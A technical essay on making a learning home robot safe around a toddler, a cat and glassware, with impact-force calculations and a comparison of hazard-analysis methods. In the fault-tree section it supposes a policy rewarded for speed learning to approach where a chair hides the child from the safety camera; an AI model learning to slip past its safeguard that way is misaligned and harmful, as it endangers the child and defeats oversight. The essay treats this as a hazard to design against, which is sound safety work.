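Suppose a robot of effective mass $m_R$ strikes a body part of effective mass $m_H$ at speed $v$. The tissue compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. Since momentum is conserved, some of the robot's energy goes into moving the body and only the rest compresses the tissue:

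$$E=\tfrac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

Here μ is the *reduced mass* of the pair, which is always smaller than either mass. A spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with force $F$ has stored an energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

$$\frac{F^2}{2k}=\tfrac12\,\mu v^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For the example robot and an adult's chest, the inputs are a force of 280 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m), 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the chest, which is the specification's value. The reduced mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg, and the limit is

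$$v=\frac{280}{\sqrt{8\times 25{,}000}}\approx 0.63\ \text{m/s}.$$

The speed limit depends little on the person's mass. It falls only to 0.60 m/s for a mass of 75 kg instead of 40 kg.

The specification estimates the robot's own mass in a collision as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, so 10 kg corresponds to an arm with 18 kg of moving parts carrying 1 kg. According to Zanella and colleagues, experiments have shown that this estimate is often too cautious but can be too low in some arm positions. If the base is rolling when the hand strikes, the mass of the base counts too. The simplest remedy is to keep the arm folded inside the outline of the base whenever the robot drives.

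The permitted speed is lower if the robot can trap the person. A chest against a wall cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinite mass, and the reduced mass μ becomes the robot's full 10 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the maximum speed is 0.28 m/s.

The speed limit is lower still for the face, where the force limit is 65 N. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives 4.4 kg as the specification's effective mass for the skull and forehead. If the face is assigned the same mass, the speed limit is 0.14 m/s in free impact. At 1 m/s, the example robot's hand would strike an adult's face with about 480 N, more than seven times the force limit. Even at 0.4 m/s, the force would be about 190 N. A speed limit of 1 m/s is therefore much too high for any robot whose hand can reach a face.

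### Why the adult limits fail for a child

The obvious way to adapt the calculation to a toddler is to change the mass. With a 12 kg child in place of the 40 kg chest, and the adult force and stiffness left as they are, the reduced mass falls to 5.5 kg and the limit becomes

$$v=\frac{280}{\sqrt{5.45\times 25{,}000}}\approx 0.76\ \text{m/s}.$$

The formula would allow the robot to hit a two-year-old 21% faster than an adult, because a lighter body is pushed away more easily and less of the energy goes into compressing its tissue. But the child would be thrown backwards at about 0.34 m/s, nearly three times as fast as the adult, and the formula does not account for the fall that may follow.

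The larger error comes from keeping the force limit of 280 N and the stiffness of 25 N/mm, which are values for an adult's chest. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so if a child can tolerate only half as much force, the permitted speed also halves. The force a child can tolerate is largely unknown, and it matters more than the child's mass, which is easy to measure.

### What is known about children's tolerance

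In *Mechanical pain sensitivity of deep tissues in children*, Han, Hong and colleagues (2012) pressed a probe against the forearms of 505 children aged 4 to 11 and asked them to say when it began to hurt. At the middle of the muscle, four- and five-year-olds reported pain at about 0.7 kg/cm², about a quarter of the 2.5 to 2.9 kg/cm² measured in adults in an earlier study.

That ratio is uncertain, partly because different examiners may have measured the adults and the children differently. The children's average also nearly doubles between the ages of five and six, from 0.71 to 1.35 kg/cm², which may partly reflect how well children understand the question. The study included no two-year-olds. The absolute values can't be compared with the robot limits, because DGUV's pressure limit for the same part of the forearm is about seven times the adult threshold cited here, presumably because the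 methods differ. Still, a quarter is a better starting point than assuming children are as tolerant as adults.

Crash tests measure injury rather than pain. Paez-Granados and Billard drove a mobility robot into a dummy of a three-year-old, 1.05 m tall and weighing 15 kg (*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, 2022). They used the head injury criterion (HIC), which is calculated from the head's acceleration over 15 milliseconds, to assess blows to the head. The car industry accepts HIC values up to about 500, where the risk of serious injury is 5%.

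| Speed | HIC, blow to the head | Serious chest injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | No significant risk |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | No significant risk |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 (14% risk of serious injury) | 32% with a 60 kg robot, 51% with a 133 kg robot |

These results do not justify a hand speed of 1 m/s, because the tests assessed the risk of serious injuries such as skull fractures, and the robot struck with a broad, flat nylon plate. A robot's fingers are narrower and can reach an eye or a mouth. The girl in Hubei lost four teeth, an injury that a dummy's accelerometers would not register.

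In a simulation from the same study, a blow to the head of a child under 18 kg caused concussion with the robot moving at only 0.15 m/s. It is unclear whether this is the closing speed, because the simulated robot speeds seem to allow for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s. A closing speed of 0.15 m/s would also be hard to reconcile with an HIC of 10 at 1.0 m/s. A limit should not be based on this figure alone, but it is a reason to be cautious about the head.

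Falls were the more consistent danger. In 7 of the 14 tests with the child dummy, its head hit the concrete floor hard enough to make serious injury more likely than not. Paez-Granados and Billard found this risk even at the lowest speed they tested, so a slow collision that does no harm by itself can still injure a child by knocking them over. The tests may overstate the risk, because a dummy can't step back or put out its hands and most homes have softer floors, but toddlers are also unsteady on their feet.

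In the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, ISO noted that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits existed for pain or injury from impacts. In a footnote to a referenced standard on how fast people approach machines, it advised users to consider whether the standard's numbers suit elderly people and children. ISO also suggested that later editions might include figures for children, older people and pregnant women. The 2024 draft has clauses on collisions and on instability while carrying loads, but none of its listed annexes is devoted to contact limits.

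Makers can test robots with equipment from the car industry. The dummies that ISO (2015) recommends for frontal crash tests include one that represents a 12-month-old and two that represent a three-year-old. To cover two-year-olds, who fall between these sizes, makers should use both. ISO (2007) also describes a test with a child's headform, designed for car bonnets and speeds up to 11 m/s. A robot hand moves so much more slowly that the headform's sensors may hardly respond.

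To protect fingers, the robot needs limits on gaps as well as forces. The toy-safety standard ISO 8124-1 requires any hinge gap that admits a 5 mm rod to also admit a 12 mm rod, so that it cannot pinch a finger that fits inside. For adults at machines, ISO 13854 requires a gap of at least 25 mm to avoid crushing a finger. A motor-driven joint is stronger than a toy's hinge, so the gaps in the example robot's arm should stay either below 5 mm or above 25 mm as the arm moves. A laboratory can check the narrow gaps with the finger-shaped test probes specified in IEC 61032, which include one 5.6 mm across for children up to three.

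### A speed limit for the example robot's hand

DGUV advises makers to design the workplace so that a robot cannot touch anyone's head, and says that it must never touch the eyes or larynx. In the example flat, no layout can guarantee this, because the toddler's face is level with the table top and an arm working higher up reaches the faces of seated adults. The hand therefore has to be slow and soft enough to touch a face safely.

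Padding helps a great deal, because it acts as a second spring in series with the tissue. Suppose the maker covers the hand and forearm with 2 cm of foam that has a stiffness of 5 N/mm. Together with the face's 75 N/mm, the combined stiffness is

$$k=\left(\tfrac{1}{75}+\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{-1}\approx 4.7\ \text{N/mm}.$$

The safest assumption is that the robot traps the head against something, so μ is 10 kg. This also avoids the odd result for the light child, because the person's mass no longer matters. For an adult, the limit is

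$$v=\frac{65}{\sqrt{10\times 4{,}700}}\approx 0.30\ \text{m/s}.$$

At this speed, the foam also keeps the force on every other part of the body to about 65 N, which is below the adult limits for those parts. For the toddler, the maker can apply the ratio from the pain measurements and allow a quarter of the force, about 16 N. The permitted speed also falls to a quarter, which rounds down to 0.07 m/s. This assumes that a quarter of the tolerable pressure means a quarter of the tolerable force, and that a child's face is as stiff as an adult's. Neither assumption has been tested for two-year-olds.

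A hand moving at 0.07 m/s takes 14 seconds to cross a metre. If it travels 4 m for each of the 60 objects it handles a day, it needs just under an hour, which fits into the robot's two hours of daily work. The 0.07 m/s limit should therefore be the default. The robot may move at 0.3 m/s only when it has confirmed that no child is in the room, and this check is then a safety function.

Foam on the hand doesn't soften the rim of a plate that the hand is carrying. Without the foam, the same calculation for the toddler gives 0.02 m/s, which is hardly practical, so a robot carrying something hard has to rely on distance. A child running at 1.5 m/s, the speed that Paez-Granados and Billard use in one of their scenarios, covers 0.75 m in half a second. If the robot needs that long to detect the child and stop, it should begin to stop when the child is 1 m away.

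The maker then has to confirm these calculations by measurement. DGUV describes an instrument with a force sensor behind a spring as stiff as the relevant body part. The tester fixes the instrument in place, lets the robot run into it and records the force at least 1,000 times a second. The tester must either switch off any limit on speed or force that is not a safety function or assume the worst case, so the result can't depend on the policy having learned to move gently. DGUV also calls for new measurements after a change of program, but a measurement of the hardest contact the limiter allows stays valid when the policy changes.

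The base can hit people as well. The lowest speed in the crash tests was 1.0 m/s, and falls were already a problem at that speed, so the example robot's base is limited to 0.3 m/s and has a soft bumper that stops it on contact. The 0.3 m/s limit is a judgement, since the tests included no collisions at that speed.

### The cat

The hedgehog tests showed which mower designs did less damage, but their results can't be converted into a safe limit for the force of a robot's arm or wheel on a cat. In studies of painkillers, veterinary researchers have measured the pressure at which cats react, but they use a small probe on a leg, so the threshold is of little help when a wheel runs over a tail. Even without a known safe force, designers can do a lot to make contact less likely or less severe.

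The wheels are the main danger. Each wheel of a 40 kg, four-wheeled robot presses on the floor with about 100 N, which would be unsafe for a tail at any speed. A flexible skirt around the base, ending 5 mm above the floor, would push the tail aside before a wheel reached it and keep out a toddler's fingers. The maker can test the skirt with a dummy tail in several positions, including on carpet, where the gap may change.

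A cat can fall asleep against a parked robot, so the base should check its bumper before it starts, make a sound, and travel the first 10 cm at no more than 0.05 m/s.

By a rough calculation, the arm's padded hand moving at 0.3 m/s would hit a free-standing 4 kg cat with at most about 35 N, slightly less than the cat's weight. A healthy cat's legs take more force than that when it jumps off a table, but this doesn't show that a blow to the ribs or head would be safe. The force could reach 65 N if the arm trapped the cat against a wall. The robot should therefore slow to the toddler limit of 0.07 m/s when it detects the cat within reach. If it fails to detect the cat, the 0.3 m/s limit and the foam still reduce the force of a blow. A vet should review both numbers, as they are guesses based on mechanics.

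### Glasses, plates and hot drinks

The maker can calculate limits for objects from their dimensions and weights, then test those limits at low cost by breaking many items, such as glasses, in a laboratory.

**Grip force.** A glass slips if the friction from the gripper's two fingers is too small to hold it. With a friction coefficient $f$, an object of mass $m$ and an upward acceleration $a$, each finger has to press with at least

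$$F_{\text{grip}}=\frac{m\,(g+a)}{2f}.$$

For a damp glass of 0.3 kg, with $f$ = 0.25 and an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the grip force needed is 6.2 N. Adding a 50% margin gives a little over 9 N, so the limit for the example robot is 10 N. The maker should squeeze samples of each type of glass until they break, and exclude any type that fails below 30 N. The robot can then explore grips between about 6 and 10 N without crushing an undamaged glass. A cracked glass may still break, and only an inspection before the lift could prevent that.

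A push at height $h$ topples an object of mass $m$ whose base extends a distance $b$ from its centre when the force exceeds $mgb/h$, provided the object doesn't slide first. A push of only 0.34 N, applied 15 cm above the table, tips over an empty wine glass that weighs 0.15 kg and has a foot 7 cm across. This is about a fiftieth of the force permitted on the toddler's face, so an arm that is gentle enough for a child can still knock over a glass. The limit for glasses therefore has to be a distance rather than a force. The example robot must keep every moving part at least 3 cm from any glass that it isn't about to grasp.

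By the same formula, a steady push of about 11 N at a height of 55 cm is enough to tip a 12 kg toddler backwards if the child's heels are 5 cm behind the centre of mass. Most children would step back, but a robot should not depend on it. The hand may therefore press on a person with at most 10 N after the first impact.

A robot can spill a drink by moving it too abruptly. When a mug accelerates sideways at $a$, the surface of the drink tilts by an angle whose tangent is $a/g$. A mug with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the rim, spills when the surface tilts by about 14° relative to the mug. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² tilts it by 3°, and a sudden start can double this because the liquid overshoots. If the gripper also tilts the mug by up to 5°, the total is about 11°, leaving a small margin. Repeated jerks can still build up a wave, particularly at three or four per second, so the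 maker should test the movements with coloured water. An abrupt protective stop can exceed 0.5 m/s², so the fallback has to resolve the conflict between stopping quickly and keeping the drink in the mug.

**Distance from edges.** A glass near the edge of a table may fall when someone bumps the table, and a toddler may reach it. The example robot must leave at least 10 cm between an object's base and any edge. For glass, knives and hot drinks, it must also leave 10 cm beyond the child's furthest reach, which the parents can measure at each surface with a tape measure and a favourite toy. If the toddler can reach 35 cm across a dining table that is 90 cm wide, the robot may put a glass only on the centre line, 45 cm from the edge, so it should use the kitchen worktop instead. The parents have to repeat the measurement every few months as the child grows.

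These object limits are weaker protection than the speed limits, because the robot has to see a glass to stay 3 cm away from it, and clear glass is hard for cameras to detect.

### The limits for the example robot

In the table, "measured" values are those the maker or owner measures on the actual people or objects. "Borrowed" values come from measurements or rules for other people or products, and "assumed" values rest mainly on judgement. None of the contact forces for the toddler or the cat is measured.

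| What is limited | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hand speed, by default | 0.07 m/s | Assumed: a quarter of the adult value |
| Hand speed with no child in the room and no cat within reach | 0.3 m/s | Borrowed: force limit for an adult's face |
| Foam on hand and forearm | 2 cm thick, at most 5 N/mm | Measured on the finished robot |
| Peak force on a child | 16 N | Assumed: a quarter of the adult value |
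| Steady push on a person | 10 N | Assumed: calculated for a toddler who does not step back |
| Distance from a child at which a robot carrying something hard begins to stop | 1 m | Assumed: half a second to detect and stop |
| Speed of the base, with the arm folded | 0.3 m/s; 0.05 m/s for the first 10 cm | Assumed |
| Gaps at moving joints | Below 5 mm or above 25 mm | Borrowed: toys and industrial machines |
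| Gap under the skirt | 5 mm | Assumed: test with a dummy tail |
| Grip on a glass | 10 N per finger | Assumed, until the maker has tested samples to breaking |
| Clearance from standing glasses | 3 cm | Assumed |
| Acceleration with an open drink | 0.5 m/s² | Measured: size and filling level of the mug |
| Tilt of an open drink | 5° | Measured: size and filling level of the mug |
| Distance of a placed object from an edge | 10 cm | Assumed |
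| Distance of glass, knives and hot drinks from the toddler | 10 cm beyond the child's reach | Measured in the flat, with an assumed margin |

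## Choosing a hazard-analysis method

A limit protects people only from hazards that somebody has thought of. The first hazards for the example robot came from injury records, but those records describe other machines and human accidents, and a robot that learns may cause harm in new ways. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and their causes. Engineers developed most of the methods for machines that behave the same way every day, so an assessor has to know the assumptions behind each method before using it on a learning robot.

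One case illustrates the differences. Through practice, the example robot has learned that the quickest place to put a wine glass is a low shelf beside the dining table. It lifts the glass securely, carries it upright and sets it down unbroken, but within the two-year-old's reach. All its sensors and motors work, and the policy does what its training rewarded.

### The ISO 12100 checklist

An assessor who follows ISO 12100 first writes down the machine's limits: its tasks, users, surroundings and foreseeable misuse. The assessor then goes through lists of typical hazards and estimates the risk of each one that applies. If a risk is too high, the maker first changes the design, then adds safeguards, and relies on warnings only for the remaining risk. The assessor repeats the process after every change. For home robots, ISO suggests using the hazard list in ISO 13482, which is not exhaustive,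 and the more general list in ISO 12100 for less common hazards.

ISO's guidance includes a risk graph that combines four factors into a risk index from 1 to 6: whether the injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, whether the hazardous event is very unlikely, occasional or frequent, and whether the person can get out of the way. For the example robot, one line might read, "Broken glass on the floor; deep cut to the toddler; serious, frequent exposure, frequent event, no chance to avoid; index 6."

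The guidance includes a worked example of a similar robot, a one-armed machine weighing 150 kg that fetches and carries in older people's homes. The assessors removed several hazards by narrowing the robot's limits of use. It may not handle knives or very hot objects, and it works only where there are no steps. This is an easy and legitimate way to reduce risk, but the maker of a learning robot has to build such exclusions into the robot as well as state them in the manual.

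The method assumes that the machine's hazards resemble those on the lists. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) criticises the procedures in ISO 12100 as too generic for robots' particular problems. An assessor using ISO 13482 would at least see that autonomous decisions can be wrong, but would still have to think of the low shelf.

The checklist is a sound first step for a learning robot. When the robot's policy changes, a cut remains just as severe, but it may happen more or less often. The assessor should therefore estimate the risk index for the worst behaviour that the limits allow.

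### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a machine's parts. According to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), engineers define the scope, list the ways each part can fail, and work out the causes and effects of each failure. They then rate how severe each failure is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, usually on scales from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number.

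The entry for one of the example robot's sensors, with invented ratings, could be: "Finger force sensor reads too low; gripper squeezes harder than 10 N; glass breaks in the hand; 7 × 3 × 4 = 84." The number is only a rough guide to what to fix first, because a rare eye injury rated 10 × 2 × 4 gets the same 80 points as a frequent scratch rated 4 × 5 × 4.

FMEA assumes that accidents begin when a part fails, and that engineers know how each part can fail. These assumptions are reasonable for a force sensor but not for a learned policy. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional control software has separate modules for perception, planning and movement, which engineers can check one at a time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning maps observations directly to actions. In an FMEA it would get a single row, "policy chooses a wrong action", with every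 accident the robot could cause listed as a possible effect.

FMEA therefore works well for the robot's fixed parts but poorly for its learned policy. An engineer using it would probably miss the low shelf, because no part has failed.

### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event. The analyst asks which combinations of events could cause it, links them with "and" and "or", and breaks each cause down until only basic events remain, such as a broken wire. The smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the unwanted event are the *minimal cut sets*. An analyst who knows the probability of each basic event can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

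Suppose the example robot may lift a glass only when a camera network sees no child nearby. The unwanted event is a glass breaking within a metre of the toddler. For this to happen, the robot has to drop a glass, the toddler has to be that close, and the network has to miss the child. With invented figures for the three, the rate is

$$0.03\ \text{per hour}\times 0.1\times 0.001 = 3\times 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour},$$

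or three per million robot-hours. If one in 50 of these events sends the child to hospital, the result is 0.06 injuries per million hours, which is within the target of 0.1.

Now suppose the reward counts glasses delivered per hour. The robot must wait whenever the camera sees the child, so training favours any habit that reduces waiting. The policy may learn to approach the table from a side where a chair hides the child. The robot drops no more glasses than before, and the camera network has not changed, but the network now misses the child 1 time in 20. The injury rate rises to 3 per million hours, 30 times the target.

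The original calculation used probabilities from one version of the policy. Engineers can look up the rate at which a motor wears out, but they can't use past failures to predict what a policy will learn next. The calculation also multiplied the probabilities, which was correct only while the events were independent. Learning can break that independence, because a reward for speed favours situations in which a safeguard doesn't act.

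The structure of the tree remains useful. It shows that the camera network is the only safeguard between a dropped glass and a nearby child, whichever policy the robot runs. The analyst can also keep the hardware probabilities if the new policy doesn't load the hardware more heavily or use it more often. But a fault tree starts from an unwanted event, so someone has to think of "glass within reach" before the analysis can begin.

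### Hazard and operability study

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the process industries, such as chemical manufacturing. A team divides a process into parts, picks parameters such as flow and temperature, and combines each with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late" and "other than" to identify possible deviations. Combining "reverse" with "flow", for example, suggests a liquid running backwards through a pipe. For each plausible deviation, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations.

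A robot has no pipes, so *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) combines the guide words with elements of diagrams drawn in UML, a standard notation. The diagrams show the robot's tasks, the messages between person and robot, and the robot's operating modes. One of the robots was MIRAS, a motorised walker that helps older people stand up, walk and sit down. MIRAS must be in front of the patient before the patient stands up. Combining this condition with "no" gives the case where the patient tries to stand while the walker is out of position, and may fall. MIRAS can also learn a patient's profile, and one recommendation was that a human operator should validate the standing-up profile.

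The same technique identifies the hazard of the low shelf. Applying the guide word "other than" to the action "place glass" gives a case where the robot leaves the glass whole and upright on a surface other than the worktop, and a toddler reaches it. The resulting requirement is that the robot should place glasses only on listed surfaces.

HAZOP requires the team to specify what is supposed to happen. This is difficult for a learned movement because the robot explores by trying grips and paths that nobody specified, so every trial would count as a deviation. The team can instead specify the intended outcome, such as a glass ending up whole, on a permitted surface, with nobody close by. Deviations from an outcome stay relevant when the policy changes, so HAZOP works well for learned movements if the team uses it this way.

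Guiochet also points out that the diagrams don't record conditions such as lighting. This matters in a home, where the same task may go wrong differently in the dark. The team should therefore repeat the exercise for a few typical conditions, such as a brightly lit breakfast, a dimly lit evening and a table full of guests.

Guide words can also help find harms other than injury. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method for looking for ethical hazards of an assistive robot, including damage to human dignity.

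### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every component may have worked. She treats safety as a problem of control. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injured child, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
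3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a given context because the controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them, or stops them too soon or continues them too long.
4. Work out why each of these could happen, and derive requirements to prevent it.

In the third step, the example robot's analyst might write, "The policy commands the gripper to open while the glass is over a surface that the toddler can reach." This leads almost immediately to the requirement that the gripper stay closed around a glass unless the surface is on a permitted list. The analyst can write this requirement without knowing why the policy prefers the shelf.

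The fourth step is harder because an analyst can't read a neural network's weights to see which wrong belief or missing signal would produce the command, as they could with an ordinary controller's program. Senczyszyn and colleagues used experiments for this step, testing a simulated delivery drone that had learned by reinforcement learning to fly through a forest. They trained the policy on the whole mission but tested it separately in each phase, such as obstacle avoidance and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they varied the wind and the arrangement of the trees.

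| Wind speed | Success rate in avoiding obstacles |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if conditions closely matched its training. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because they ran 20 flights in still air, and 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The more useful finding is that the drone got past a single tree on all 20 flights but sometimes came closer to it than the required 0.25 m. The success rate alone would not have shown this safety violation. The researchers then changed the reward and added training in wind, but did not report how the retrained policy performed.

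A maker could likewise test the example robot's approach, grasp, carrying and placement separately, and disrupt each with wet glasses, moved chairs and poor light. The maker should record every breach of a limit as well as every failed task.

Other researchers have extended the analysis to cover learning itself. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, including a reinforcement-learning controller that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. The researchers found that the steps still worked, but they added a type of cause that analysts of conventional systems rarely consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system can do without matching changes to its safeguards. The low shelf is an example, because it was harmless until the robot learned to use it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues,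 2023) adds control loops for the development process. The unsafe control actions for a household robot would then also include "the maker releases a policy that nobody has tested with a high chair at the table".

STPA works well for a learning robot. Its list of unsafe control actions stays valid as long as the robot's commands and the household stay the same, but any explanation that refers to one version of the policy stops being valid when that version is replaced.

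### The SOTIF method of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation they meet. Developers describe what the system should do and its limits. They identify harmful behaviour, then look for weaknesses in the specification or performance and for the *triggering conditions* that expose them, such as glare on a camera. After improving the system or restricting its use, they test it in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example through long trials in varied conditions. They keep monitoring the system after release.

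*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes this process as background to a safety case for the learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. Developers applying it to the example robot might find that low evening sun behind a clear glass can make the camera misjudge the position of the rim, so that the hand pushes the glass off the table. They might then require the robot to confirm the position by touch before closing the gripper. They might also find the low-shelf problem, which arises because the specification tells the robot to clear the table without saying where glasses may go.

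SOTIF assumes that the developers finish the function before they validate it. Online learning violates this assumption, because a scenario that was safe when tested may become hazardous as the robot keeps learning. SOTIF suits a robot that receives its updates in batches much better, because the maker can build up a catalogue of triggering conditions and test every new policy against it before release. The standard applies to road vehicles, so a robot maker would be using it voluntarily.

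### Do failure-based methods miss a policy that works as trained?

The main argument for STPA and similar methods is that FMEA and fault trees start from failures, so analysts who use them will overlook a policy that works as trained and still does harm. Research on robots gives this argument some support. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. It reports that many hazards came from mistimed actions or from a misunderstanding of the system's state, without any component failing.

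Tsai and colleagues describe similar evidence from a four-legged robot. Its navigation system, CORE, uses camera images to determine which areas are off limits and keeps the robot out of them. In 30 trials, the remaining failures occurred because the system misread the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place. None occurred because it failed to enforce a correct boundary, so an FMEA of the enforcement mechanism would not have predicted them.

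The argument against FMEA is too strong in one respect, because an engineer can carry out an FMEA on functions instead of parts and enter "places glass within a child's reach" as a failure of the function "put glass away". That entry covers a robot putting glass on a low shelf. But a list of parts would not prompt the engineer to write it, and an engineer who thinks of it is already reasoning from outcomes, as in HAZOP.

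Analysts who start from actions or outcomes still need to know why the policy acted if the maker wants to correct the habit by retraining. A penalty for choosing that shelf may just lead the policy to choose a low windowsill instead. The reason doesn't matter if the remedy is a limit, such as a list of permitted surfaces, which is another reason to prefer limits that learning cannot change.

Analysts who start from control actions can still overlook someone in the room. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) applied two methods to a robot that helps people put on clothes such as jackets and surgical gowns. Neither analysis covered harm to pets, relatives or others nearby, because the analysts considered other people only as a source of distraction or injury. The example robot's assessor can guard against this by listing the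 toddler, the cat and visitors among those the robot must not harm in the first step of the analysis.

Failure-based methods are still the right choice for components that protect people and do not learn, because these have fixed jobs and known ways of failing. They include the force sensors, the brakes that hold the arm up when the power is off, the speed limiter, and the *safety filter*, a component between the policy and the motors that checks each action and changes or blocks unsafe ones. An FMEA might reveal that a worn shoulder brake lets the arm sink onto a child's hand after a power cut. A fault tree might show that one loose connector disables both the limiter and the sensor that should detect the limiter's failure. For the safety filter, the maker can use STPA or HAZOP to help decide what it must block, and FMEA and fault trees to help establish whether it will work when needed.

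### Comparisons of methods on the same system

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups. The students analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system, so that no method benefited from an easy task or a clever group.

| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
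|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but produced the most requirements per minute, about 10% more than FMEA. The figures in the first column add up to 100%, so they seem to show how the reported requirements were divided among the methods, rather than how close any group came to a complete list. Each average is based on only three group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis, and none of the three systems learns.

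Guiochet compared two methods on a real care robot, the MIRAS walker. A workshop of safety and robotics experts used preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler method for early in a project, and found six hazards. The HAZOP study found the same six and ten more, including that the walker could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. However, the study came from the laboratory that had developed the method, and its analyst had detailed diagrams of how people would use the robot.

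Delgado Bellamy and colleagues found 105 hazards for the dressing robot with SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems, and 41 with STPA. These counts don't show which method is better, because they used SHARD to look for the robot's errors and STPA to look for the user's. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) also uses STPA to look for user errors, when a robot hands someone medicine. An analyst who applies STPA only to users leaves out the policy's commands, which are the main concern in a robot that learns.

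None of these comparisons involved a household robot that learns by trial and error. They give some reason to prefer HAZOP and STPA for finding hazards in interactions between people and robots, but they don't establish which of the two is better.

### Objections to STPA

STPA's results depend on the analyst, as critics point out, because two people may draw different control structures and think of different contexts. The alternatives have the same limitation. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) describes HAZOP, FMEA and STPA as all relying largely on human reasoning, which can make them hard to apply to new and complex systems.

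A maker can estimate how many unsafe control actions an analysis has missed by having two analysts work separately. Suppose one finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second analyst has found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If that analyst finds 60% of all unsafe control actions, the total is about 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together the two have found 36, so roughly four are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both analysts tend to miss the same actions. Two robotics engineers may both overlook hazards involving a cat, for example, so one of the analysts should be someone who knows small children or animals well.

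STPA also gives no probabilities. Analysts assume worst-case surroundings, and Senczyszyn and colleagues treat every unsafe control action as if it will lead to its hazard. This gives a manufacturer with a long list of unsafe control actions and a limited budget little help in deciding what to fix first. Defenders of STPA can reply that any probability would soon be out of date because the robot's policy changes as it learns, and that a wrong estimate is worse than none. Guiochet likewise finds that the information needed to estimate the risk of a deviation is usually too complex or impossible to obtain.

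That reply is sound for the policy's future mistakes, but the maker still needs numbers to divide the target of 0.1 injuries per million robot-hours among the hazards. The maker can estimate the severity of each harm from injury data, the reliability of the safeguards from fault trees, and the frequency of the policy's errors from the robots' logs and tests of each version.

The remaining objection to STPA is that it has no clear stopping point. Engineers finish an FMEA when they have covered every part on the list, and a HAZOP when they have combined every element with every guide word. STPA has a short list of ways a command can be unsafe, but the contexts to check them in are open-ended. The toddler may be at the table, under it or on a visitor's lap, and each position may affect whether a given command is safe.

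In Guiochet's studies, the search seems to yield fewer new hazards as it goes on. In the use-case and sequence diagrams for MIRAS, 993 deviations led to 16 hazards. For a mobile robot arm in a factory, 2,520 deviations led to 28. Most deviations led to a hazard already on the list or to none. Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. A maker could therefore stop when, say, 50 new contexts in a row have produced no new requirement. If those 50 are typical of the contexts not yet considered, fewer than about 6% of the rest would add anything. The maker should resume the analysis when the robot gets a new chore or has an accident that nobody predicted.

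### From an analysis to a safety case

To show that a robot is safe, its maker needs a *safety case* as well as the tables from a hazard analysis. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The University of York publishes free guidance on building one at two levels. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system and its surroundings, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learned component. Both contain patterns, outlines of arguments that the maker fills in.

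The unsafe release of a glass shows how the two are used together. Under SACE, the maker turns this hazard into a requirement for the whole robot, which may release a glass only if it is at least 10 cm beyond the toddler's reach. The maker then divides this requirement among the robot's parts. If the network that finds the edges of surfaces can be wrong by 3 cm, the robot has to aim for 13 cm. The list of permitted surfaces has to be in memory that learning cannot change.

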